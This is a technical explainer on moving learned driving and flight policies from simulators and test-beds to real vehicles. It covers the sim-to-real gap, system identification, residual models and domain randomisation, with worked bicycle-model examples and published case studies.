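# Transferring learned models from simulation and test-beds to real vehicles

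## What changes between the test-bed and the vehicle

Engineers develop much of the software for self-driving cars, drones and other autonomous vehicles away from the vehicle that will run it. Some of that software consists of learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting data, or from trial and error, instead of from hand-written rules. Controllers, image recognisers and fault detectors can all be learned models. A learned model that turns observations into actions, such as steering and braking, is called a policy. Engineers develop these models on a test-bed, which may be a simulator, a scale model, a laboratory rig or an instrumented trial vehicle. The platform is the particular vehicle that runs the model in service, with its own sensors and actuators (the motors and hydraulics that turn commands into movement).

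Test-beds are necessary. A simulator can repeat a near-collision a thousand times without hurting anyone, whereas road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, 2026). But every test-bed simplifies real conditions, and a model that does well on one often does worse on the vehicle. This drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap.

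### The gap as a number

Two different things go by that name. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep them apart. One is a difference between environments: from the same state and the same command, the simulator computes one next state and the world produces another, and simulated sensor readings differ from real ones too. The other is a difference between scores, and this is what matters to whoever has to put the vehicle on the road. For a policy π it is

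G = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

where J is the score the policy can expect on some task, for instance the share of runs it completes, first in simulation and then on the vehicle. A large difference between environments need not produce a large G, because a policy can be insensitive to exactly the things the simulator gets wrong.

Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of the difference, but keeping the sign is more useful. A positive G means the model performed better in simulation than in reality, which leads to false confidence. A negative G means the model failed in simulation at something it can do in reality, so engineers spend time trying to fix the model when the fault is in the simulator.

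Both signs appear in a single experiment. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran two kinds of driving software on both a small-scale car and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. The modular system detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path and follows it, in separate hand-built stages. The end-to-end system is a learned policy, a single neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it.

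| System and course | Failed runs in simulation | Failed runs on the car | G (success rate, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | +50 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | −100 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +100 |

The gap is −100 because the network had learned from real camera images of that same room, so the simulator was the unfamiliar environment. The two gaps average to zero, so a single figure for a simulator's "gap" means little unless the model and task are also given. The runs are few and the car is small. In their mapping study of 235 papers on driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that physical tests on scaled platforms are not enough on their own to establish transfer to full-size vehicles. Still, five failures out of five against none is strong evidence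 that the gap can have either sign.

### Perception, planning and control

The gap between test-bed and vehicle can enter at any stage from sensor to wheel. Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) name three stages (perception, planning and control) in *From Abstraction to Reality*, a paper that sets out a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

Perception is how the system senses and interprets its surroundings. Simulated sensors tend to produce cleaner data than real ones. On the hard course, the small car's modular system failed four times, with two collisions and two departures from the track. To find the cause, the experimenters ran the course again, giving the planner the obstacles' true positions, measured by motion capture, instead of the sensor's detections. The car then had no failures in eight runs. Perception had caused all four failures, and the problem had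 not shown up in simulation because the simulated depth readings were better than any the real sensor could deliver.

Planning is the choice of what to do. Simulated worlds are more predictable than real ones, which Noorani and colleagues say leads to overconfident decisions. Their example is a robot that plans good routes in an ideal environment but cannot find another way round when it meets an unexpected barrier. A similar case on the road would be a policy that has practised merging among simulated drivers who always give way. Of the 235 papers in the mapping study, 50 deal with how realistically the surrounding traffic behaves.

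Control is the execution of the chosen action. When the experimenters sent identical steering commands to the small car and its twin, the real car turned left with a radius of 1.79 m and the twin with a radius of about 0.98 m, which is 45% too small. On right turns, the twin's radius was off by only 0.16 m. This is probably because someone tuned the twin on right turns and the real car does not steer symmetrically.

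The controller absorbed most of that steering error by repeatedly measuring the car's position and correcting its path. When the modular system was given true obstacle positions, its simulated and real paths on the hard course lay within 0.25 m of each other, compared with 1.37 m when the car relied on its own detections. But the car was moving at well under a metre per second in a laboratory, and control errors grow with speed.

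Timing affects all of these stages. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "execution", which covers computing power, scheduling and delay. An experiment by Zhang, Caldararu and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of the Sim-to-Real Gap*, illustrates why. They drove a one-sixth-scale vehicle round an L-shaped course of cones, and its digital twin round a virtual copy, with the same software on the same model of onboard computer. The simulated runs were practically identical, but the real vehicle took a different path each time and failed some of its runs at 1 m/s. They suspected the camera, which seemed to deliver images less often than the simulated one. Both controllers were conventional and hand-designed, so the gap also affects systems without learned models. Learned models have an additional problem specific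 to them, because training can find and exploit a simulator's errors.

### A new vehicle, new sensors, new surroundings

An engineer can know that a fault is in perception or control without knowing what change caused it. It helps to distinguish three kinds of change because their remedies differ.

The real vehicle may differ from the one in the simulator or test-bed. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a method for moving driving policies from a simulator to a full-size vehicle. It lists the reasons the same command produces different motion: wheelbase, steering ratio, actuator delay, tyre grip on the road, and the low-level controllers between the policy and the motors.

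The sensors may also differ while the vehicle stays the same. Tilting a camera by a few degrees moves every lane marking in the image, so a network that has learned to steer by where the markings appear will steer wrongly.

The surroundings may also differ. The test in the unfamiliar room, listed in the table, isolates this effect because the car and camera stayed the same and only the floor, the track and the background changed. The camera-based network left the track in all three runs. The modular system, whose depth sensor does not detect floor colour, completed all three.

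In practice, several things change at once. When a delivery company moves a driving model from its cars to its vans, the wheelbase is longer, the camera is higher, and the streets are probably different too. If the model then does badly, the company cannot tell from the score alone which change caused the problem. Experiments that vary one thing at a time are therefore valuable, even though there are few of them.

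### One steering command, two vehicles

A change of vehicle is the easiest of the three to put into figures. Vehicle engineers often simplify a car by merging its two front wheels into one and its two rear wheels into one, which gives the "bicycle model". If the driver holds speed and steering constant, the vehicle settles into a steady turn:

r = v × δ / (L + K v²)

- r is the yaw rate, meaning how fast the vehicle's heading rotates, in radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees).
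- v is the forward speed in metres per second.
- δ is the steering angle of the front wheels, in radians.
- L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, in metres.
- K is the understeer coefficient, in s²/m. It sums up how the weight sits over the axles and how firmly the tyres resist slipping sideways. When K is positive, the vehicle turns less than its geometry alone would suggest, and the shortfall grows with the square of the speed.

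Suppose a policy has learned to drive a simulated car with L = 2.7 m and K = 0.002. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) it commands a steering angle of 0.02 rad, a little over one degree. The denominator is 2.7 + 0.002 × 400 = 3.5, so the car turns at 0.4 / 3.5, or about 0.114 rad/s. If the policy sends the same command at the same speed to a van with L = 3.6 m and K = 0.004, the denominator becomes 3.6 + 0.004 × 400 = 5.2, and the van turns at about 0.077 rad/s, a third less.

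In a steady turn the vehicle follows a circle of radius v/r, which is 175 m for the car and 260 m for the van. After t seconds it has moved sideways by (v/r)(1 − cos rt). After two seconds the car has moved about 4.55 m and the van 3.07 m, a difference of roughly 1.5 m. A van two metres wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side.

Some of this is easy to correct, because L can be measured with a tape and changed in the simulator. With the van's wheelbase but still the car's K, the simulator gives 0.091 rad/s and a sideways movement of 3.63 m, which is still more than half a metre too far. To find K, somebody has to drive the van, record commands and responses, and work K out from the recording, a procedure called system identification. A slow test in a yard would yield almost nothing about K, because at 2 m/s the K v² term adds only 8 mm to the car's denominator and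 16 mm to the van's. K also changes with the load and the tyres.

The example is harsher than real driving in that it holds the wheel still for two seconds while the van drifts wide, whereas a policy with a camera would steer more. But each correction also produces a third less turning than it did in training, so matching the car's turn takes about 0.030 rad instead of 0.020. The formula also leaves out the actuators' response time, and at this speed a vehicle travels two metres every tenth of a second.

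### Early history

The problem is nearly as old as learned driving. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and coarse readings from a laser range finder, and chose one of 45 steering directions. It was trained entirely on 1,200 simulated road images with varied positions, lighting and noise. Pomerleau used simulation because real images of enough different roads were hard to collect, and changing the camera's orientation would have meant collecting them again. On new simulated roads, the network came within two steps of the correct direction about 90% of the time. On the van, it followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather, performing about as well as the university's best conventional vision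 system. The simulated and real results measure different things, so the gap between them cannot be computed.

Pomerleau later reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that, when the network was trained on simulated roads, differences between synthetic and real images often led to poor driving. If the simulated roads curved less than the test road, for example, the network handled sharp bends badly. Simulating more complicated roads would have required an impossibly complex image generator. So Pomerleau dropped the simulated roads and had the network learn from a person driving the van. The new training took about five minutes, and the van then drove itself at up to 20 miles per hour.

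Around the same time, the problem came up in evolutionary robotics, a field that breeds robot controllers by mutation and selection. Breeding takes thousands of trials, so simulation is very attractive. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that it was "a near certainty" that programs which worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Three years later Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or seek a light in a simulator with no noise, with the noise measured on the real robot, or with double that amount. Then they loaded the networks onto the robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of ten.

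| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The experimenters gave the marks by eye, and each is an average over five evolutionary runs, so the decimals deserve little weight. But the pattern is the same for both tasks, and one failure shows why. A controller evolved without noise circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and because this controller was blind on one side, it hit things. Jakobi and colleagues did get nearly identical behaviour in simulation and reality, so Brooks was too pessimistic about simple robots. However, they had taken great care over the measurements, and they expected the approach to become less feasible as robots and their surroundings grew more complex.

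### Four views

Researchers now disagree about where to focus their effort. Some would fit the simulator to each vehicle, measuring the vehicle closely enough that a policy that works in simulation also works on the road. Others would train across many rough simulations. One way to do this is domain randomisation, which varies one simulator's parameters during training so that the policy copes with a range of conditions. Noorani and colleagues think this method typically assumes a small gap between simulation and reality, so they propose learning the concepts that a variety of low-fidelity simulators share. A third group would build one general model and calibrate it on board to each vehicle's measured properties, either after installation or while the vehicle is driving. Still others would learn from vehicles in service, as Pomerleau eventually did, and use the simulator to supplement real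 driving.

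## The case for fitting the simulator to each vehicle

A policy interacts with the world only through the readings it receives and the commands it sends. If a simulator responded to every command with exactly the same motion and sensor readings as a particular vehicle, every policy would perform the same on both, and G would be zero even for policies that nobody has trained yet. The main argument for fitting the simulator to the vehicle is therefore that engineers do the work once, and every controller they later train or test for that vehicle benefits.

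Fitting also lets a policy use the vehicle's full capability, whereas a policy that must work on many possible vehicles has to give up some performance. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal in a simulator fitted to its motors. Their fastest policy ran the motors at maximum torque and speed, and beat the robot's previous speed record by 25%. It reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the robot.

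No simulator copies a vehicle exactly, so the case for fitting one to each vehicle depends on how close engineers can get, how much data they need, and how long the fit stays accurate.

### System identification step by step

Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, carried out the whole procedure on a one-tenth-scale racing car. They wanted a policy to learn in simulation how to regain control after a skid, so the simulator had to model sliding tyres accurately.

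They first measured what they could directly: mass, wheelbase, outer dimensions, the split of drive torque between the axles, and the steering limits. That left 29 unknown parameters. Eight describe properties of the car and its actuators, such as resistance to rotation and the lag between a steering command and the wheels' response. The other 21 are coefficients in a formula for tyre forces.

Next they drove the car by hand, logged the commands and the resulting motion, and cut the log into 1.5-second windows. For each window they put the simulated car into the measured starting state, fed it the recorded commands and let it run without correction. The windows are short because small errors accumulate, and over a minute even a good simulator will drift far from the real path. A controller that acts 100 times a second mainly needs accurate predictions for the next second or so.

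The last step is a search for the set of parameters θ that makes the simulated and real motion most alike, which means minimising

L(θ) = Σ k_c ‖x_c^sim(θ) − x_c^real‖²

- c stands for one recorded quantity, or channel, and the sum runs over all of them: speeds, yaw rate, wheel speed, position, heading and sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it is going).
- x_c^sim and x_c^real are the simulated and measured values of that channel.
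- k_c is a weight. Without it, a channel with large numbers would swamp one with small numbers.

Their simulator provides no gradient for improving the parameters, so they used a search method that tries a batch of candidate parameter sets and centres the next batch around those that best reproduce the motion. They then checked the best set on recordings they had kept out of the fit.

The software between policy and motors needs the same care. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a simulator's default way of computing a robot arm's geometry differed slightly from the real controller's, enough to cause discrepancies before anyone had fitted any motor parameters.

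Ilie and colleagues trained their policy in the fitted simulator, with small random variations in the least certain parameters, and then ran it on the real car. They compared it with a conventional path-following controller that steers but does not brake. From an easy skid, the policy recovered in 30 of 30 runs and the conventional controller in 21 of 30. From a harder skid, the policy recovered in 28 of 29 runs and the conventional controller in 4 of 30. From the hardest, the policy recovered in 15 of 30 runs and the conventional controller in none. But they did not run a policy trained in the unfitted simulator on the car, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the success came from fitting the simulator.

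### What the recording has to contain

The recorded driving must include the behaviour that the simulator is meant to reproduce. Engineers call this exciting the dynamics. The slow test in a yard didn't reveal the van's understeer coefficient because it didn't include the relevant behaviour. Hwangbo and colleagues moved their robot's feet at 1 to 25 cycles per second while pushing the robot by hand. When the data covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the fitted model produced unnatural oscillations as soon as training began.

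*Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) covers a small electric vehicle that its developers drove in straight lines, turns, circles, S-curves and figures of eight. The unfitted simulator was already adequate for basic speed and turning commands, but it drifted outwards in the complex manoeuvres, and fitting suppressed the drift.

Plenty of varied data may still not be enough, because two different sets of parameters can produce the same motion. The bicycle model shows how. In its moving form it consists of two equations, one for sideways motion and one for rotation:

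m (v̇_y + v r) = F_f + F_r

I ṙ = l_f F_f − l_r F_r

Here m is the mass, I the resistance to rotation, v_y the sideways speed, and l_f and l_r the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. A dot means a rate of change. F_f and F_r are the sideways forces at the two axles. In gentle driving each force is proportional to the tyre's slip angle, which is the angle between where the tyre points and where it travels:

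F_f = C_f α_f and F_r = C_r α_r

C_f and C_r are the cornering stiffnesses. If the mass, the resistance to rotation and both stiffnesses all double, every term in both equations doubles and the car moves exactly as before. Vicente, James and Anderson (2021), in *Linear system identification versus physical modelling of lateral-longitudinal vehicle dynamics*, write the model in a form that shows this, with stiffness always divided by mass or by resistance to rotation. No amount of steering data can separate these quantities, so the mass has to be measured by weighing the car.

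Other ambiguities come from the choice of manoeuvre. In a steady turn, the two equations reduce to the formula from the car-and-van example, with

K = (m/L)(l_r/C_f − l_f/C_r)

The car in that example has L = 2.7 m and K = 0.002. If it also has a mass of 1,500 kg, l_f = 1.2 m and l_r = 1.5 m, then tyre stiffnesses of 100,000 N/rad at the front and about 105,000 N/rad at the rear produce this K, and so do 150,000 and 187,500 N/rad. An engineer who records only steady circles, at any speed, cannot tell the two cars apart. A sudden swerve would distinguish them, because the car with stiffer tyres settles into the turn sooner.

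In harder driving, the tyre force stops growing in proportion to the slip angle, peaks, and then falls as the tyre slides. Engineers usually describe this curve with Hans Pacejka's "Magic Formula". A simple version is F = D sin(C arctan(Bα)), where F is the force and α is the slip angle. At small slip angles, F is nearly equal to B × C × D × α. Data from gentle driving therefore determine the product of the three coefficients but barely constrain their separate values, which affect how the tyre behaves in a skid.

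### A range of simulators instead of one

When several parameter sets fit the data about equally well, picking the best one throws information away. The Bayesian version of system identification keeps them all and gives each a probability:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

On the right, p(θ) is what the engineer believed about the parameters before the test, for instance that tyre stiffness lies within the manufacturer's range. The other factor is the probability of the recorded motion if θ were true. If the prior is flat, the measurement errors follow a bell curve and the weights k_c match the size of those errors, the most probable θ is the one that minimises L(θ). Least squares then finds the peak of the distribution, and the Bayesian method also describes its width. Vicente and colleagues cite an earlier use of this approach to estimate a car's cornering stiffness.

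During training, the engineer draws a new θ from this distribution at the start of each run. The policy therefore trains on both cars that driving in steady circles could not distinguish, and on all plausible cars between them. This resembles domain randomisation, except that the range comes from measurements of the vehicle.

The width can be wrong if the model leaves something out. *DRF* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a vehicle-modelling project at Baidu, used a model that also estimated the uncertainty of its position corrections. If the errors followed a bell curve of the predicted width, about 5% of true values would fall more than two standard deviations from the prediction. In the project's best version, 23% did along one axis and about 1% along the other.

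### Learning what the equations leave out

Some parts of a vehicle are very hard to describe with equations. ANYmal's legs have motors that act through springs, with several layers of software and delay in between, and an earlier physical model of this kind of actuator needed nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues used ordinary physics to simulate the robot's rigid parts and trained a small neural network to model the actuators. The network takes a joint's speed and its distance from the commanded position, now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds, and predicts the torque that the joint will produce.

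Collecting the data took less than four minutes, because the robot has 12 identical actuators and data can be recorded from all of them at once. The network's average error on held-out data was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised actuator with no delay. The network's error rose to 0.97 when the trained policies were running, because the robot moved differently than it had during data collection.

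They then repeated the policy training with the idealised actuator, and again with a physical model that they had spent more than a week tuning. Both policies fell over before completing a single step on the real robot, whereas the policy trained with the learned actuators walked. This is an unusually direct test of the value of fitting, because only the actuator model changed and the policies ran on hardware. The actuator network needs torque sensors, which many machines lack. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes later versions that do not need them, and argues for returning to a few physical parameters that engineers can check and stress-test, although this approach is less flexible.

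A residual model takes the idea further. It leaves the physics model in place and learns whatever error remains:

next state = physics model(state, command) + learned correction(state, command)

This approach corrects the simulator's output. *World Translation* (2026) distinguishes it from methods that alter the simulator's input so that the unchanged physics yields a more realistic result. Soloiu, Sutton and colleagues (2026) correct the actuator response in *Data-Driven Calibration of Vehicle Simulations for Accurate Control Response*, presented at the SAE congress. They recorded wheel speeds on an experimental vehicle and trained a network to predict the real wheel speeds from the last 30 speed commands. The simulation uses that prediction to correct how the simulated vehicle responds to a command.

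Baidu became interested in residual models because it runs many vehicles. Jiang and colleagues point out that the weaknesses of conventional vehicle models cause much more trouble when a company has to model many vehicles with different mechanics. They trained a residual model, which corrects an existing learned model, on the equivalent of about 92 hours of driving. Ordinary driving includes a lot of straight road, so they sorted the data into 102 categories of speed and command and balanced the amount in each.

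To test the result, the researchers fed recorded commands into the model and compared its path with the real one. Without the correction, the average position error was 4.3 m over ten seconds and 34 m over whole drives of about a minute. The correction reduced these errors to 1.0 m and 5.1 m. A five-metre error would put a car in the wrong lane, but the test is severe because nothing corrects the simulated car's course. The bigger limitation is that all the data came from one Lincoln MKZ, so the work shows how well the method can fit a car but not how much data the next vehicle in the fleet would need.

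Fitting the simulator to a vehicle may take very little driving or computing, at least for the tyres. Dikici, Ghignone and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Based On-Track System Identification for Scaled Autonomous Racing in Under a Minute*, used 30 seconds of driving and three seconds of computing on a one-tenth-scale car. The usual way to identify tyres is to drive slow, steady curves in a large open space. They instead drove a few laps of the track, using a simple controller that requires only the wheelbase. They trained a network with 58 parameters to predict the errors of a rough bicycle model. They then simulated the steady-curve test in the corrected model, gradually turning the steering wheel, and fitted the tyre formula to the results. They put the improved tyre values back into the bicycle model and repeated the process, and after six rounds the values stopped changing.

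A conventional controller using these tyre curves lapped the track in 8.10 seconds on average, against 8.16 with curves from the open-space method. The two sets of curves agreed up to slip angles of about 0.15 rad at the front and 0.13 at the rear. They diverged at larger angles because the car had rarely reached them.

They also tried ordinary least squares on the same laps. It gave the lowest yaw-rate error of all, 0.066 rad/s against 0.106 for their own method, but it underestimated the tyre forces so badly that the car could not complete a lap. A small average error one time step ahead did not guarantee a model that a controller could use. There was a related problem in the robot-arm work. Fitting brought the simulated joints to within two degrees of the real ones, but the small remaining error still caused failures on the most delicate tasks.

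### Swift, the racing drone

The best-known success of residual models is Swift, a racing drone described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). Swift flies with only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time.

Its developers first trained a policy in an unadjusted simulator, which took 50 minutes. They flew that policy round the real track three times, about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system in the room recorded the drone's true position. The flights exposed two sorts of error, and the developers modelled them differently:

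- Perception: the drone's estimate of its own position, speed and orientation wandered, and it wandered differently on each flight. They fitted Gaussian processes, which yield a range of plausible errors for each situation, and drew fresh samples from that range during training. In spirit this is the Bayesian approach.
- Dynamics: the drone's real acceleration differed from the simulated one in much the same way each time. Here a simple rule was enough. For any state and thrust command, they looked up the five most similar recorded moments and used the average error.

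They put both corrections into the simulator and continued training there for a fifth as many steps as before. A second round of flying and correcting changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds.

To measure how much the corrections added, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a policy trained in the uncorrected simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed optimal path. All four completed the track in an idealised simulator. When the experimenters made the aerodynamics or the sensor errors realistic, Swift slowed only slightly, but none of the other three could finish a single lap.

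This comparison is limited evidence because it took place in simulation, and the sensor errors in the test came from the same fitted model Swift had trained on. The experimenters acknowledged that it was unfair to compare Swift with methods that had no access to real data. When they gave the other methods the sensor-error model too, those methods improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably. The races show that the whole system works on a real drone, but nobody raced one without the corrections to see how far it would get.

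The fit is also narrow because its data came from one drone on one track. The developers warn that Swift can fail if the track looks different, for example because the lighting has changed.

### A full-size aircraft

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force rebuilt as a test aircraft. Learned policies have flown it since December 2022, always with a safety pilot on board. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the first flights had no major problems but showed some differences from the simulated results.

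The X-62A's flight computer can make the aircraft handle like other types, and AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, states that it imitated an F-16 for those tests. Engineers can therefore narrow the gap between simulator and aircraft by adjusting the simulator and, to some extent, the aircraft. No ordinary vehicle offers this option, so success on the X-62A is weaker evidence for other platforms than it first appears.

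Shield AI supplied some of the software, and one of its engineers writes in the company's *Autonomy for the World* that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". Shield AI tested its policies in simulation, then on real aircraft hardware on the ground, and then in the air. Pilots still found one learned behaviour too aggressive in flight. The engineers added a constraint to the training, and Shield AI reports an immediate improvement. A closer fit to the aircraft's aerodynamics might not have exposed this problem, because the simulator lacked the pilots' judgement.

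A later project, Have Remy, follows this approach more closely. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes more than 100 test points flown on the X-62A, with policies that had trained in simulation and passed through a high-fidelity F-16 simulator. Bolt Flight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* adds that engineers had calibrated this simulator to the X-62A's own aerodynamics and control laws, which the company's account does not mention. After flights, engineers reproduced the observed behaviour in simulation and could develop and test a correction within hours. A well-fitted simulator allows this speed because engineers can reproduce a fault on the ground and fix it without flying again to look for it.

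The developers reported all these results themselves. Lockheed Martin calls the transfer robust, but neither it nor Shield AI gives success rates in simulation alongside those in flight, so an outsider cannot calculate G. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports eight more flights, which used live sensor data. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned policy was flying a converted standard F-16, one of a group that the Air Force is modifying. That group may provide a more telling test, because engineers could use several aircraft of the same type to find out whether each needs its own simulator.

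### Wear, charge and load

One objection to fitting the simulator to each vehicle is that the vehicle changes after the test. Ilie and colleagues state that their car's behaviour varies with battery level and tyre wear, and that identification narrows the gap between simulator and car but does not close it.

Small changes in tyre stiffness can have a large effect on K, because the formula for K subtracts two nearly equal terms. If the rear tyres of the example car lose 10% of their stiffness, K drops from 0.002 to about 0.0013, and at 20 m/s the car turns about 9% more sharply for the same steering angle. The stiffer pair of tyres fits the steady-circle data equally well, but with that pair the same 10% loss lowers K only to 0.0016. A simulator fitted with the wrong pair would therefore match the car's steady turning on the day of the fit but mispredict it once the rear tyres soften.

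When engineers understand why a vehicle's behaviour changes, they can add the cause to the simulator. The speed of Swift's motors depends on battery voltage, for example, so its simulator includes a model of the battery running down. Engineers can also refit the simulator using new data. After Dikici and colleagues switched their car to softer tyres, refitting with 30 seconds of new driving and one second of computing cut the average lap from 8.75 to 8.5 seconds. Refitting continually during operation would amount to the on-board calibration that a rival view proposes.

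A policy may also tolerate changes to the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues' policies kept working for more than three months on a robot in heavy use, even though it gained about 2 kg and received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. However, these policies had trained on 30 versions of the robot with randomly altered masses and dimensions. Ilie and colleagues also varied their fitted values, typically by about 5%. So even people who fit their simulators carefully add some randomisation to cover what the fit misses.

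### When a simpler model fits better

The other objection concerns the physics. Vicente and colleagues recorded 108 km of driving in a Lancia Delta on public roads in Piedmont, used part of it to fit several models, and tested them on the remaining 59 km. One was a detailed physical model with four wheels and the Magic Formula tire model. Another was a simplified, linear version of the same physics. The third was also linear, but its coefficients had no physical meaning; an algorithm chose the values that best predicted speed and yaw rate from the pedal, brake, slope and steering signals. In the table, 100% is a perfect match, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average.

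| Model | Fit for speed | Fit for yaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed physical | 68.9% | 43.0% |
| Linear physical | 3.4% | 62.5% |
| Linear, no physical meaning | 80.2% | 63.5% |

The detailed model should have been the most accurate, but it wasn't. Vicente and colleagues blame the difficulty of finding its parameters, even though they restarted the search 1,000 times from different values. Their published coefficients support this explanation. In the tyre formula, they give a sideways force that peaks at about 0.4 degrees of slip and changes direction at about 0.9 degrees, which no real tyre does. The coefficients still fit the recordings, since ordinary road driving contains few of the hard manoeuvres that would have ruled them out.

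The result is evidence against adding physical detail that the data cannot pin down, but not against fitting, because the winning model was also fitted to that one car. The linear physical model did practically as well as the winner on yaw rate, with only a few unknowns to find. It failed on speed because air resistance grows with the square of speed, which the linear version could not represent.

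The winning model learned from one car in normal traffic, and because it is linear, it cannot represent a tyre that loses its grip. It may well be the better simulator for a policy that keeps a car in its lane. Ilie and colleagues could not have used it, because their policy had to learn what happens after the tyres lose grip. They needed the 21 tyre coefficients, which they had no chance of finding without recordings of a sliding car.

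## The case for training on many imprecise simulations

To fit a simulator, engineers need recordings of the relevant driving, such as the skids in *Race to Recovery*. They have none for a road that no one has driven, and a good fit goes out of date as the tyres wear. Some researchers therefore assume that no simulator will ever match the vehicle, and would train the policy in many simulators that are wrong in different ways. A way of driving that works in all of them can't depend on the errors of any one, so it is more likely to work on the vehicle too.

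Rough simulators are also fast and cheap to run. Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple, reduces traffic to boxes moving on a map. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gigaflow runs 360,000 times faster than real time on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs under $5 per million km. One training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving.

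### One simulator, many vehicles

Domain randomisation is the simplest way to get many simulators, because it needs only one. At the start of each practice run the computer draws new values for parameters such as mass, tyre grip or steering response, and the policy has to drive whatever vehicle results. Training searches for the policy

π* = arg max_π E_{θ ~ p(θ)} [ J_sim(π, θ) ]

- θ is one set of simulator parameters, as in the previous section.
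- p(θ) is the distribution from which the computer draws θ.
- J_sim(π, θ) is the score that policy π can expect in the simulator with those parameters.
- E is the average over all the draws.

Fitting the simulator is the special case in which p(θ) puts all its weight on one best estimate. Unlike the Bayesian version, pure domain randomisation needs no data from the vehicle. The engineer picks wide parameter ranges and hopes that they include the real vehicle's values.

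The term "domain randomization" comes from work on perception. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector on simulated images with random and deliberately unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A year later, Peng and colleagues varied the dynamics instead. Their policy learned in simulation to push an object with a robot arm while masses, friction and other properties changed from run to run, and it performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation.

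### How wide to make the ranges

Gym-Khana's *Sim2Real Transfer*, a guide to a simulator for training cars to drift and to recover from skids, gives an example of narrow ranges. The simulator multiplies each chosen parameter by a random number:

θ′ = θ × X, where X ~ N(1, σ)

X follows a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation σ of 5% for mass, 3% for the largest steering angle and 2% for resistance to rotation. The simulator cuts off anything beyond three standard deviations. The simulated mass of a 1,500 kg car would therefore range from 1,275 to 1,725 kg, with about two thirds of the draws within 75 kg of the true figure. The simulator also keeps related parameters consistent. If the centre of gravity moves away from the front axle, it moves closer to the rear one by the same amount, so the wheelbase stays the same.

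Gigaflow's ranges are much wider. Road users are between 0.8 and 7 m long, and their response to steering and throttle varies from 0.8 to 1.25 times normal. Half the multipliers fall below 1 and half above, because an even spread over the whole range would give too many vehicles that respond more strongly than normal.

Even a small amount of variation can determine whether a policy transfers. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a simple simulator and tested them in CARLA, a more detailed simulator where the car responds less directly to commands. They multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, their policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress in CARLA. Both environments were simulated, so this is evidence of transfer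 between simulators, not to a real vehicle.

A range of 0.9 to 1.1 would still miss the van from the earlier example, because at 50 km/h understeer reduces its turning to about 82% of what its wheelbase alone would give. The policy might still cope, since it can correct when the van drifts. But an engineer can easily choose a range that looks reasonable and leaves out the real vehicle.

Making every range very wide does not solve the problem either. In the Khepera experiments of 1995, controllers evolved with twice the measured noise transferred less well than those evolved with the measured amount. Too much variation can also make the task so hard that the policy learns nothing.

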